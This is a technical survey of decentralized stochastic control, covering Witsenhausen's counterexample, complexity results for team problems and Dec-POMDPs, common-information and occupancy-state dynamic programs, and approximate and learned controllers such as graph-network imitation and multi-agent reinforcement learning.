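The Gaussian counterexample is intractable in the sense that nobody has found a formula for its optimal law, or an efficient algorithm guaranteed to approach the optimal cost. NP-hardness applies to infinite families of inputs, so it does not apply to the single problem with k = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. Olshevsky states that hardness results for the discrete version have no implications for the original. They do matter for a general theory that covers all distributions. A general formula for the optimal law would be of little use unless a computer could evaluate it efficiently, and NP-completeness rules that out unless P = NP.

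A single continuous problem can also be hard because the time needed to solve it may grow quickly with the required accuracy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis construct such a problem by placing an infinite sequence of larger and larger discrete team problems in smaller and smaller regions of one smooth cost function. The binary digits of the optimal cost then successively encode the answers to all the discrete problems. They prove that there is a smooth team problem that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve if and only if P differs from NP. Under a stronger assumption, they construct one whose cost function is easy to compute.

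Neither construction uses Gaussian variables. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis remark that similar results are possible for Witsenhausen's problem if its variables need not be normal. For the Gaussian version, the convergence result in *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* means that exhaustive search on a fine enough grid can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but the number of control laws to check grows exponentially with the number of grid points. Nobody has shown whether a much faster method with the same guarantee exists.

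The discrete Witsenhausen and team problems have polynomial-time algorithms if and only if P = NP. Dec-POMDPs are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. If P = NP, then EXP = NEXP, and exponential time is enough to solve Dec-POMDPs. If EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists believe, Dec-POMDPs require more than exponential time in the worst case.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

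If P differs from NP, no NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the time required could still be less than exponential, such as n^(log n). For more precise bounds, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses, that each involve three variables. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

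In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis with proofs that their AI models had found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

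2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O stands for a constant multiple. The algorithm also works when each clause has any other fixed number of variables.

NP-completeness and NEXP-completeness results rest on reductions, so they don't depend on the hypothesis, and neither does the proof that P differs from NEXP. Bounds derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, though some may still be true. One such bound implied that the obvious method of finding k mutually connected vertices in an n-vertex graph, which takes about n^k time, is essentially the best possible.

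The refutation also disproves a lower bound for the one-shot team problem. The map-coloring reduction works for arbitrary graphs, including those that no map can represent. Under the hypothesis, this would have implied that the team problem takes at least 2^(cN) steps for some c > 0, where N is the number of possible observations for each controller. With four actions, two bits specify the response to each observation, so 4N bits specify both controllers' rules. Each costly combination in the table rules out one setting of four of these bits, which makes it a clause with four variables. The new algorithm can therefore decide in less than exponential time whether the team can avoid every cost.

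This speedup has no practical value so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. For example, it does not improve on existing methods for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. According to the *Computational Complexity* post, a deterministic algorithm can now solve any problem whose certificates take T steps to guess and check, and it needs about 2^O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T)) steps, slightly fewer than exhaustive search. For a Dec-POMDP, T is exponential in the size of the input, so the running time is still doubly exponential.

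## Recovering a state from shared information

Controllers that act separately often share some of what they know. Two heating units might exchange their logs every morning, or both might receive the same weather report. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, used this shared information to convert the team's problem into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The conversion is exact and restores a state and a dynamic program, but the single decision-maker has to choose functions instead of actions.

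### A coordinator who knows only the common information

Each controller's history consists of *common information*, which every controller knows, and *private information*, which is the rest. An imaginary coordinator knows only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives each controller a *prescription*, which is a function from private information to actions. The controller applies this function to its own private information and takes the resulting action.

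Nayyar and colleagues first apply the idea to a team that acts only once. Two controllers observe the same public bit, each also observes a private bit, and each has two possible actions. A control law assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 16 possible laws and there are 256 pairs of laws. The coordinator sees the public bit, then chooses a prescription for each controller that assigns an action to each value of its private bit. Each controller has 4 possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the public bit separately, so 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations are enough to find the optimum.

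The controllers can carry out the coordinator's strategy without an actual coordinator. Its choices depend only on common information, so each controller can compute them and follow its own part. Conversely, a coordinator can reproduce any joint policy by substituting the common information into each control law and giving each controller the resulting function of its private information. The coordinator's problem and the original decentralized problem therefore have the same optimal cost.

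### The coordinator's dynamic program

The coordinator's hidden state s consists of the physical state x and the private information p₁ and p₂ of the two controllers. Its action is a pair of prescriptions, γ₁ and γ₂. Its observation z is whatever the controllers add to the common information after acting. If b is the coordinator's belief about s, Bayes' rule gives the next belief

b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′, z | s, γ₁, γ₂) b(s) / Z,

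where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the lamp game, agent 1's belief depended on a rule for agent 2 that the designer had not yet chosen. The same dependence appears here, but the rule is now the coordinator's own latest action. A lone controller's belief depends on its past actions in just the same way, so backward induction works again:

V(t, b) = minimum over γ₁, γ₂ of { E[c(x, γ₁(p₁), γ₂(p₂))] + E[V(t+1, b′)] }.

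The coordinator meets both requirements of the original proof. It has perfect recall because common information only accumulates, and it alone chooses both prescriptions. It can therefore use a Markov policy whose state is the belief b. Each controller's action then depends only on its private information, b and the time, so the controllers can discard the rest of the shared record.

In the lamp game, both agents know X1 at the start, and both know afterward whether the lamp is on. Let q be the coordinator's probability that X2 = 1, which is 0.1 or 0.9 depending on X1. Agent 1 has no private information, so its prescription is simply a guess, which is correct with a probability equal to the larger of q and 1 − q. Agent 2's private information is X2, so it has four possible prescriptions. The best is to light the lamp only for the less likely value of X2. The guess is then always right, and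 the expected score is

1 − 0.2 min(q, 1 − q),

or 0.98 for both starting beliefs.

The advantage of a state becomes clearer if the game lasts ten rounds. Suppose the bit flips with probability 0.1 before each round, and agent 1 sees the initial bit and after that only the lamp. Agent 1 has 4,092 histories and 2^4092 policies. For the coordinator, q always lies between 0.1 and 0.9 when agent 2 uses the lamp, because the bit has just had a chance to flip. By the formula above, no round can earn more than 0.98. Lighting the lamp for the less likely value earns 0.98 in every round, for a total of 9.8, so it is optimal. This means agent 2 lights the lamp whenever the bit has changed since the previous round.

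Nayyar and colleagues show that all the controllers can switch together from the whole shared record to the summary without any loss in performance. Improving one controller at a time could not have established this result, because if controller 2 uses the whole record, controller 1 may need it too to predict controller 2's actions.

The proof requires that the shared record never lose any of its contents, since otherwise the coordinator could no longer update its belief from the previous one. The rules for what to share and what to keep privately must also be fixed in advance. If the contents of a private memory could depend on the shared record, that record would have to become part of the state, which would then keep growing.

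### Counting prescriptions

A controller with two actions and d private binary observations has 2^d possible private strings and therefore 2^(2^d) prescriptions.

| Private observations, d | Prescriptions per controller | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 65,536 | about 4.3 billion |

A single controller with all the information would compare only four joint actions. The coordinator must search among the pairs in the table at every belief it might reach, and the possible beliefs form a continuum. Even one step can be hard, because at the last decision the coordinator faces the one-shot team problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved NP-complete.

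The size of the private strings depends on what the controllers share. Mahajan and Mannan list several earlier uses of similar ideas for particular arrangements. The general method covers all the following cases.

| Arrangement | Common information at time t | One controller's private information |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with a delay of n steps | everything up to time t − n | its last n observations and n − 1 actions |
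| Sharing every n steps | everything up to the last exchange | its observations and actions since then |
| Sharing actions only | all past actions | all its observations |
| No sharing | nothing | its whole history |

With delayed or periodic sharing, each controller's private information stays bounded. If the team runs forever and discounts future costs, a coordination policy that doesn't change over time can then be optimal. When controllers share only their actions, their private information grows with every observation, so this result doesn't apply in general.

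In some systems, the dynamics make old private observations unnecessary. In one example that Nayyar and colleagues discuss, each controller sees the state of its own subsystem, and all controllers see one another's past actions and a global state that links the subsystems. The controllers can then discard their old local states without loss. The current local states are also independent given the common information, so the coordinator can store a separate belief for each. With ten subsystems of ten states each, it stores 100 probabilities instead of 10 billion. But the coordinator must still search a large set of prescriptions. If each controller has two actions, it has 2^10 = 1,024 possible prescriptions, and the team has 2^100 combinations.

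### Sharing with a delay

In 1971, Witsenhausen proposed delayed sharing as a case between full sharing and none. Each controller immediately knows its own observations and actions, and learns everyone else's after n steps. He asserted without proof that the controllers can replace the shared record with a belief about the state right after the last shared action. This belief doesn't depend on the control laws, because the record contains all the observations and actions that led to that state.

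Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand proved in 1978 that the assertion is true for a delay of one step and false for longer delays. A constructed example shows how it can fail with a delay of two steps. Two independent heat gains, h₁ and h₂, are about to affect a room, and each is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1.

1. At step 1, unit 1 measures h₁ and unit 2 measures h₂.
2. At step 2, the room is h₁ + h₂ degrees too warm. Unit 1 reads this sum. Unit 2 has no new reading and cools the room by u₂ degrees for free.
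3. At step 3, unit 1 cools the room by u₁ degrees without taking another reading. The cost is (h₁ + h₂ − u₂ − u₁)² + u₁².

By step 3, both measurements from step 1 are in the shared record. Unit 2 should remove u₂ = h₂, the part it knew about. Unit 1 can then work out that h₁ degrees remain and remove half of them. The expected cost is 0.5.

Witsenhausen's summary keeps only the state that followed step 1, which is the sum h₁ + h₂. Unit 1 then observes the sum but not h₂, so it can't determine how much unit 2 removed. The best laws become u₂ = ⅔h₂ and u₁ = ⅓(h₁ + h₂), and the expected cost rises to 0.667. By Radner's theorem, no pair of laws using this summary does better, because unit 2's action doesn't affect what unit 1 observes.

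Any further effect of h₁ and h₂ on the room depends only on their sum. Unit 1 still needs h₂ itself because unit 2 used it to choose an action that is not yet in the shared record. With a delay of one step, the record already contains all past actions, so this problem doesn't arise.

#### The corrected summaries

A correct summary took decades to find. Kurtaran proposed a replacement for longer delays but fully proved it only for the final time step. In *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (2011), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis considered his argument for earlier steps incomplete. They could neither complete it nor find a counterexample, and proved two other results instead.

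The first summary uses the coordinator's belief about the state and everyone's private information. In the room example, this belief shows at step 3 that h₁ degrees remain. The second summary keeps Witsenhausen's belief and adds the rules that the controllers used during the last n − 1 steps, with the shared data filled in. Of these rules, only unit 2's from step 2 matters in the example. Since h₂ is now shared, that rule gives u₂ = h₂. Unit 1 subtracts u₂ from the sum and again removes half of the remainder. With a delay of one step, there are no rules to add, so the second summary reduces to Witsenhausen's.

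A control law therefore affects the second summary for only n − 1 steps after its use. Nayyar and colleagues call this *delayed separation*. With a single controller, the separation is immediate. With delayed sharing, the designer can still work backward in time but has to choose functions at each step.

*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* notes that the theory of static teams also works well for one-step delays, but that extending it to arbitrary delays remains a challenge, mainly because of Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample.

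#### Attempts to choose actions directly

*On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) proposes a dynamic program that minimizes over actions. A hypothetical manager solves the team's problem using a belief that doesn't depend on the control laws, and according to a theorem in the paper, each member arrives at the same solution from its own information. But the manager's belief is conditional on everyone's private data, so the recursion gives the cost for a controller with pooled information. In the room example, such a controller would know h₁ and h₂ at step 2 and could remove the whole deviation at a cost of 0. No pair of separate laws has a cost below 0.5, so the manager's solution and the members' solution can't agree in general.

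*Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* (Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi, 2026) also returns to minimizing over actions, but gives each controller its own dynamic program. Controller 1's program holds the other controllers' best strategies fixed and uses two beliefs. The private belief covers the physical state and the other controllers' private information, given everything controller 1 knows. The common belief can be Witsenhausen's original one. Controller 1 then compares actions, as a lone controller would.

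The resulting conditions are necessary and sufficient for person-by-person optimality, which is weaker than team optimality. In the lamp game, never lighting the lamp and always guessing X1 would satisfy these conditions, although that pair scores 0.9 instead of 0.98. Each program also takes the other controllers' strategies as input, so the designer has to solve all the programs together. Charalambous and colleagues present their result as settling the problem Witsenhausen raised in 1971, but it leaves open how to find the best of the person-by-person optimal strategies without searching over functions.

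The dynamic program based on common information still applies when the controllers share nothing, a case that Nayyar and colleagues cover. The coordinator's belief is then an unconditional distribution, because there is no common information to condition on.

### Planning with nothing in common

When the controllers share no information, the coordinator observes nothing. At every step it chooses a rule for each controller, and that rule must now cover the controller's whole history. The coordinator's belief is a distribution over the physical state and all the controllers' histories. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, call this distribution an *occupancy state*.

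Write ζ(s, θ) for the probability that the physical state is s and the controllers' histories are θ. If the chosen rules assign the joint action a to θ, and the controllers then observe z, the next occupancy state is

ζ′(s′, (θ, a, z)) = Σₛ ζ(s, θ) P(s′, z | s, a).

The planner learns nothing that would rule out any possibility, so there is no division by Z. The rules chosen so far determine the next distribution. In the lamp game, suppose a planner ignores that both agents know X1. The four combinations of X1 and X2 have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Once the planner tells agent 2 to light the lamp when the bit flips, it knows without observing it that the lamp is on in the two cases that each have probability 0.05.

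A Dec-POMDP thus becomes a deterministic MDP whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. Its Bellman equation is

V(t, ζ) = maximum over joint rules π of { R(ζ, π) + V(t+1, ζ′) },

where R(ζ, π) is the expected immediate reward. The best policy in this MDP is a list of rules, one for each step, which the controllers can carry out separately.

This conversion saves little computation by itself. In the previous section's example, two controllers each make five decisions, with two possible actions at each decision and two possible observations between decisions. At the fifth decision, each controller has 16 possible observation histories, so there are 2^32 pairs of rules. The earlier choices could have led to as many as 2^30 occupancy states. Trying every pair of rules for each state takes 2^62 evaluations, the same as trying every joint policy.

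A better algorithm can exploit the shape of the value function. For any fixed plan, the expected future reward is a linear function of the occupancy state. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear. A plan made for one occupancy state therefore gives a lower bound on the value of every other. Dibangoye and colleagues describe an algorithm that combines these lower bounds with upper bounds, examines the occupancy states that look most promising, and stops when the bounds meet at the initial occupancy state. It performed well on medium-sized test problems, but the exponential growth of the occupancy states still limits it.

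They also shrink the occupancy state. An agent can replace its history with a summary that predicts its own next value and the expected reward, and the planner then needs only a distribution over the physical state and these summaries. The agent's belief about the physical state and the other agents' histories is always such a summary, but some problems may allow smaller ones.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classifies both the coordinator's POMDP and the occupancy-state MDP as exact reductions because they preserve the value of each joint policy, and therefore the set of optimal policies. An exact reduction need not be small. An algorithm can solve a finite MDP in polynomial time if its states and actions are listed explicitly, but no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP, so no polynomial-time method can convert every Dec-POMDP into an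 equivalent MDP listed this way. Garrido-Merchán also points out that updating an occupancy state requires knowing the transition and observation probabilities, so agents that have to learn them can't use the reduction directly.

### When sharing makes planning faster

Some forms of information sharing reduce the computation substantially. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives algorithms that find nearly optimal team policies in quasi-polynomial time. Such times grow like n^(log n), faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 and 2^n is about 10^301.

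The algorithms replace the growing shared record with an approximate summary and solve one planning step for each of its possible values. If the summary predicts rewards to within ε₁ and shared observations to within ε₂, the policy's total reward over H steps falls short of the optimum by at most 2(Hε₁ + H²ε₂). With ten steps and both errors at 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.22.

The guarantee requires three assumptions. Observations must be informative enough that clearly different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations, so that old shared data soon become unimportant and a short summary is enough. The belief based on common information must not depend on the policy. The search for prescriptions must also have a structure that makes it easy, such as turn-taking, in which only one controller matters at a time, or nested sharing, in which one controller privately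 knows everything the other knows.

Turn-taking removes the double exponential because the planner can choose an action for each private string separately. With four private bits and two actions, this takes 16 × 2 = 32 evaluations instead of searching through 65,536 prescriptions. Choosing separately is valid because, under the assumption about beliefs, no choice changes how the team will interpret later observations. In the lamp game, by contrast, the meaning of an unlit lamp depends on what agent 2 would have done for the other value of X2.

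Nested sharing works similarly. Suppose controller 1 knows two private bits, and controller 2 knows those bits and two more. For each of controller 1's four possible strings and two actions, the planner can find controller 2's best action for each of the four values of the extra bits. This takes 4 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 64 evaluations, whereas checking every pair of prescriptions would take 16 × 65,536, or about a million.

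A known lower bound for such problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In 2022, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for a single controller with informative observations, and proved that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm could be much faster. A team that shares everything immediately is equivalent to a single controller, so the bound also applied to such teams. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with the 3-SAT algorithms described in the previous section, so this argument no longer rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

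## Approximate methods and learned local controllers

When controllers share little information, searching over prescriptions soon takes too much computation, so designers use policies that work well but may not be optimal. They can improve one controller at a time, limit what each controller remembers, tune a simple control law by gradient search, or train local controllers to copy a centralized one.

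### Improving one controller at a time

In alternating improvement, the designer fixes every policy except one controller's, finds that controller's best reply, then repeats this for the next controller. Each step requires solving only a single-controller problem and cannot lower the team's reward. With finitely many policies, the procedure ends at a person-by-person optimum, which may be far from the team's best, as with the linear pairs in Witsenhausen's problem.

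*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. Suppose each agent initially chooses A with probability 0.9. For agent 1, choosing A then gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, while choosing B gives −8.4. Agent 1 switches entirely to A, agent 2 does the same, and the team settles at a reward of 2. It reaches 6 only if agent 2's initial probability of choosing A is below 4/7.

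To avoid such traps, Sinha and colleagues replace the expected reward E[X] with

(1/λ) log E[exp(λX)],

which gives extra weight to high rewards. With λ = 1, A is worth 1.89 to agent 1 and B is worth 3.70, so agent 1 chooses B and the team reaches 6. The algorithm gradually lowers λ to 0, which restores the original objective. It also mixes each new reply with the old policy. Otherwise the policies would become deterministic after one round, and the team would never reach some situations in which better actions might exist.

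They tested the method on standard benchmarks, including Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. Over 50 steps, the full method scored 54.11 in the best of five random starts. Without the risk-seeking objective, it scored 47.95. Without the mixing, it scored −100, the same as if both agents had listened at every step.

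The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it guarantees only that, at the end, no agent can raise the reward by changing its rule at a single time step. Always listening meets this condition. If only one agent opens a door, the team earns 9 for the treasure or loses 101 for the tiger. Opening a door after one sound therefore has an expected reward of −7.5, compared with −2 when both agents listen. Opening after two matching sounds has an expected reward of 5.7, but the agent must store the first sound and act on it later. Changing only the rule for storing the sound or only the rule for acting on it doesn't raise the reward, just as lighting the lamp is useless while the other agent ignores it.

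### Limiting memory

A controller can save memory by keeping only its latest observations. The two controllers in the earlier example, with five decisions, two actions and two possible observations, have 2^62 joint policies. If each uses only its two latest observations, it distinguishes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15 situations instead of 31. That leaves 2^30 joint policies, which a computer could check in about a second instead of 146 years.

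A window of recent observations loses everything older, however important. A *finite-state controller* instead has a fixed number of memory states, and its rule maps the current observation and memory state to an action and the next memory state. With two memory states, it can store indefinitely whether an alarm has ever sounded, which no finite window can do.

For a single controller, *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a 2008 result by Yu and Bertsekas that policies based on a finite history can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. When memory is scarce, the choice of what to store matters. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) compares several methods, including a window of recent observations, on eleven single-controller benchmarks, giving each method the same memory budget. RECAP, which builds its memory from representative beliefs, came first or tied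 for first on nine and second on the other two.

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of memory in teams. With one memory state, an agent reacts only to its current observation. The last column gives the better result from two algorithms that search for history-based policies.

| Total reward over 50 steps | 1 memory state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
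| Dec-Tiger | −80.90 | 54.11 | 71.64 | 69.71 | 81.03 |
| Cooperative box pushing | 1112.67 | 1192.46 | 1200.06 | 1204.52 | 1209.80 |
| Mars rovers | 126.43 | 126.34 | 127.24 | not tested | 128.95 |

Memory is essential in Dec-Tiger but adds little in the other two tasks, even though their models are much larger. The drop from 71.64 to 69.71 must come from the search, because a controller with four memory states can match one with three by leaving a state unused. The history-based scores are not always optimal either. Over 100 steps of Mars rovers, the better history-based algorithm scored 249.92 and a controller with three memory states scored 253.93, although a controller with its full history could have copied the three-state policy.

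The experiments did not include a centralized policy, but one that sees the tiger in Dec-Tiger would have both agents open the treasure door at every step, earning 20 each time for a total of 1,000. In this task, not seeing the state therefore lowers the team's score far more than having only three or four memory states.

### Gradient search

Another approach is to fix the form of the control law and adjust only its parameters. For example, each controller might multiply its current readings by constant gains. Gradient search then repeatedly changes all the gains slightly in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

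For a single controller that sees the state of a linear system with quadratic cost, this search converges to the optimum from any stabilizing law. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) shows that if a single controller has noisy observations and stores as many numbers as the system has state variables, every local minimum is also global.

With several controllers, the stabilizing laws may form separate regions. In the earlier example with two subsystems, the gains a and b had to have opposite signs. A search that started with a positive a could not reach the designs with a negative a, because every path between the two regions passes through unstable laws, whose cost over an unlimited horizon is infinite.

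Feng and Lavaei (2020), in *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers*, proved that the number of separate regions in this set can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) describes systems in which the number of regions is at least a Fibonacci number: 5 for four state variables, 89 for ten and 10,946 for twenty. Any stabilizing law is the unique optimum for some quadratic cost, so the best law may lie in any of these regions. Without prior knowledge of where to start, a designer may need to try exponentially many starting points. A smooth change of variables can't make such a problem convex, because it can't join separate regions.

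Adding damping to the model can join separate regions of stable laws. In the example with two subsystems, the law a = b = 0 multiplies the deviations by −2 every two steps. If damping shrinks them by a further 30 percent per step, the factor becomes −0.98 and the law is stable. The search can then pass from one region to the other. *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) applies this idea to a system with four state variables, for which 1,000 random starts led to five different local optima. The experiment raised the damping in small steps, starting each search from the previous solution. By the time the damping reached about 0.2, all the suboptimal paths had ended and the search followed a single path. A designer can then reduce the damping and follow the better solution back to the original system.

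Liu, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, instead let some controllers observe others' actions before choosing their own. Suppose controller 1 sees both x₁ and x₂, while controller 2 sees x₂ and the action u₁. Their laws are

u₁ = −(k₁₁x₁ + k₁₂x₂) and u₂ = −k₂x₂ + ℓu₁.

Substituting the first law into the second gives

u₂ = −ℓk₁₁x₁ − (k₂ + ℓk₁₂)x₂.

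If k₁₁ is not zero, the designer can give x₁ and x₂ any weights in u₂ by choosing ℓ and k₂. The two controllers can then reproduce the best centralized law, although controller 2 never sees x₁. Controller 2 gets the missing information from u₁, so this relies on u₁ being communicated exactly and immediately.

The extra freedom makes the search less reliable. When k₁₁ is close to zero, ℓ may have to be very large, and the search can drift toward infinity. Liu and colleagues restore convergence by penalizing large values of ℓ. They also give conditions under which the search reaches the centralized optimum, but only if it starts close enough.

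Some networks allow a stronger guarantee. *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems* (2022) studies systems in which the effect of a disturbance on the best centralized actions decays exponentially with distance. Each controller can then ignore everything beyond a certain distance. If that distance is large enough, the system remains stable and the cost stays close to the centralized optimum.

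### Imitating a centralized controller

A centralized controller is often easy to design but impossible to deploy, because no robot in a large swarm can observe all the others. Designers can still run it in simulation as a *teacher* with access to the full state, and train local controllers to copy it. Once deployed, each local controller uses only its own measurements and the messages it receives.

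*Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to flocking, in which robots with random initial velocities must match velocities without colliding. The main simulations had 100 robots, each of which could communicate only within 1 meter. The teacher computed each robot's acceleration from the positions and velocities of the entire flock.

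Each robot first computes six numbers from its immediate neighbors. Two are the sum of its velocity differences from them, and the other four are sums of their relative positions, weighted to emphasize close neighbors. A *graph neural network* then combines data along the communication links, using the same learned weights for every robot. Write x(i, n) for robot i's six numbers at step n. The delayed aggregation works as follows:

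y₀(i, n) = x(i, n),
yₖ(i, n) = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ yₖ₋₁(j, n−1).

The sum runs over the robots that can send data to robot i at step n, and sᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from j. So y₁ combines neighbors' data from one step ago, and y₂ combines data from two hops away and two steps ago. Each robot has 18 inputs, which come from its own data, y₁ and y₂. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units turns them into an acceleration. Robots forward sums instead of lists of individual measurements, so their messages don't grow with the size of the flock.

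Training used 400 simulated trajectories of 200 steps each and minimized the squared difference between the network's accelerations and the teacher's. If the teacher had controlled every trajectory, the network would have seen few of the situations its own mistakes lead to. Tolstaya and colleagues therefore used a method called DAgger, which sometimes lets the network act during training but still records what the teacher would have done. The probability of following the teacher fell by 0.7 percent after each trajectory until it reached 0.5.

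Networks given two to four layers of data, including data from beyond the immediate neighborhood, had about a tenth of the cost of a network given only the robot's own six numbers. They usually did better than a hand-designed local controller, but not when the communication radius was 4 meters.

Gama, Tolstaya and Ribeiro (2020) measured the gap to the teacher in *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Controllers*, using 50 robots with a communication radius of 2 meters. The cost was the variance of the robots' velocities, summed over time. The table gives the lowest average cost for each type of controller among nine network settings.

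| Controller | Cost | Relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized teacher | 52 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent graph network | 77 | 1.48 |
| Delayed aggregation network from 2019 | 82 | 1.58 |
| Linear local law | 345 | 6.63 |

The recurrent network also stores a learned summary of the past, which lets it use data older than the latest few messages. It worked equally well when Gama and colleagues trained it on 50 robots and tested it on 100. But the 48 percent gap to the teacher could come from missing information or imperfect training, and nobody knows the lowest cost any local controller could achieve.

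*Synthesizing Decentralized Controllers with Graph Neural Networks and Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that a controller trained to imitate a stable one is not guaranteed to be stable either. In their simulations, Tolstaya and colleagues sometimes saw a serious failure in which a few fast robots flew out of communication range and formed a separate flock. These robots could not rejoin the others because they no longer received information about them.

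### What a centralized teacher cannot teach

A learner can match its teacher only as far as its local information allows. Suppose a robot must pass a pillar, and only the teacher knows which side is blocked. The teacher steers left (−1) and right (+1) equally often. The learner minimizes its squared error by choosing the average, 0, and drives straight into the pillar. A controller designed for local information might slow down and look around the pillar first. The teacher never needs to look, so the training data contain no examples of this behavior.

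The teacher has no reason to signal either. In the lamp game, a teacher that sees X2 never lights the lamp. If agent 2 copies this, agent 1's best imitation is to guess X1, and the pair scores 0.9 instead of 0.98. More data, a larger network or DAgger would not help, because the teacher would still leave the lamp off.

The loss is larger in Witsenhausen's benchmark problem. A teacher that retains x0 applies no control at the first step and reaches a cost of zero. Controller 1 can copy this exactly, but controller 2 has only its noisy reading, so the pair's cost is 0.9615, nearly six times the best known cost.

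Imitation can still teach controllers to send useful messages over a separate channel. In a recurrent graph network, neighbors exchange learned summaries, and training adjusts these summaries to help the neighbors copy the teacher. But training penalizes any physical action that differs from the teacher's, even one that would inform another controller.

### Learning from the shared reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts policies according to the rewards they produce, so it can in principle find signals that no teacher uses. Like alternating improvement, it can also get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

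In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory improves policies learned this way. They compared memoryless networks with recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past, in 37 scenarios, and trained each kind with ten random seeds and two standard algorithms. One algorithm, MAPPO, uses information from all agents to estimate future rewards during training, but the agents act only on local information, so the study did not test a centralized policy.

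Memory counted as helpful if the recurrent networks earned significantly more and their actions depended on the past as well as the current observation.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | moving particles | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX | combat between teams of units | 12 of 12 |
| MaBrax | joint control of a robot's body | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked, first version | cooking with full observation | 0 of 5 |
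| Overcooked, second version | cooking with hidden information | 0 of 11 |
| Hanabi | card game | 0 of 1 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43 percent), although the trained policies' actions depended on the past to some degree in all of them. Among the particle tasks, memory helped most when one agent had to use a narrow message channel to tell another where to go. It raised the reward by 14.84 in that task, compared with 2.50 in a task where agents spread out to cover different landmarks.

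Weak training can also explain the lack of a benefit. In Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own and rely on hints from earlier turns. Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant benefit in Hanabi to the algorithms' failure to use memory well.
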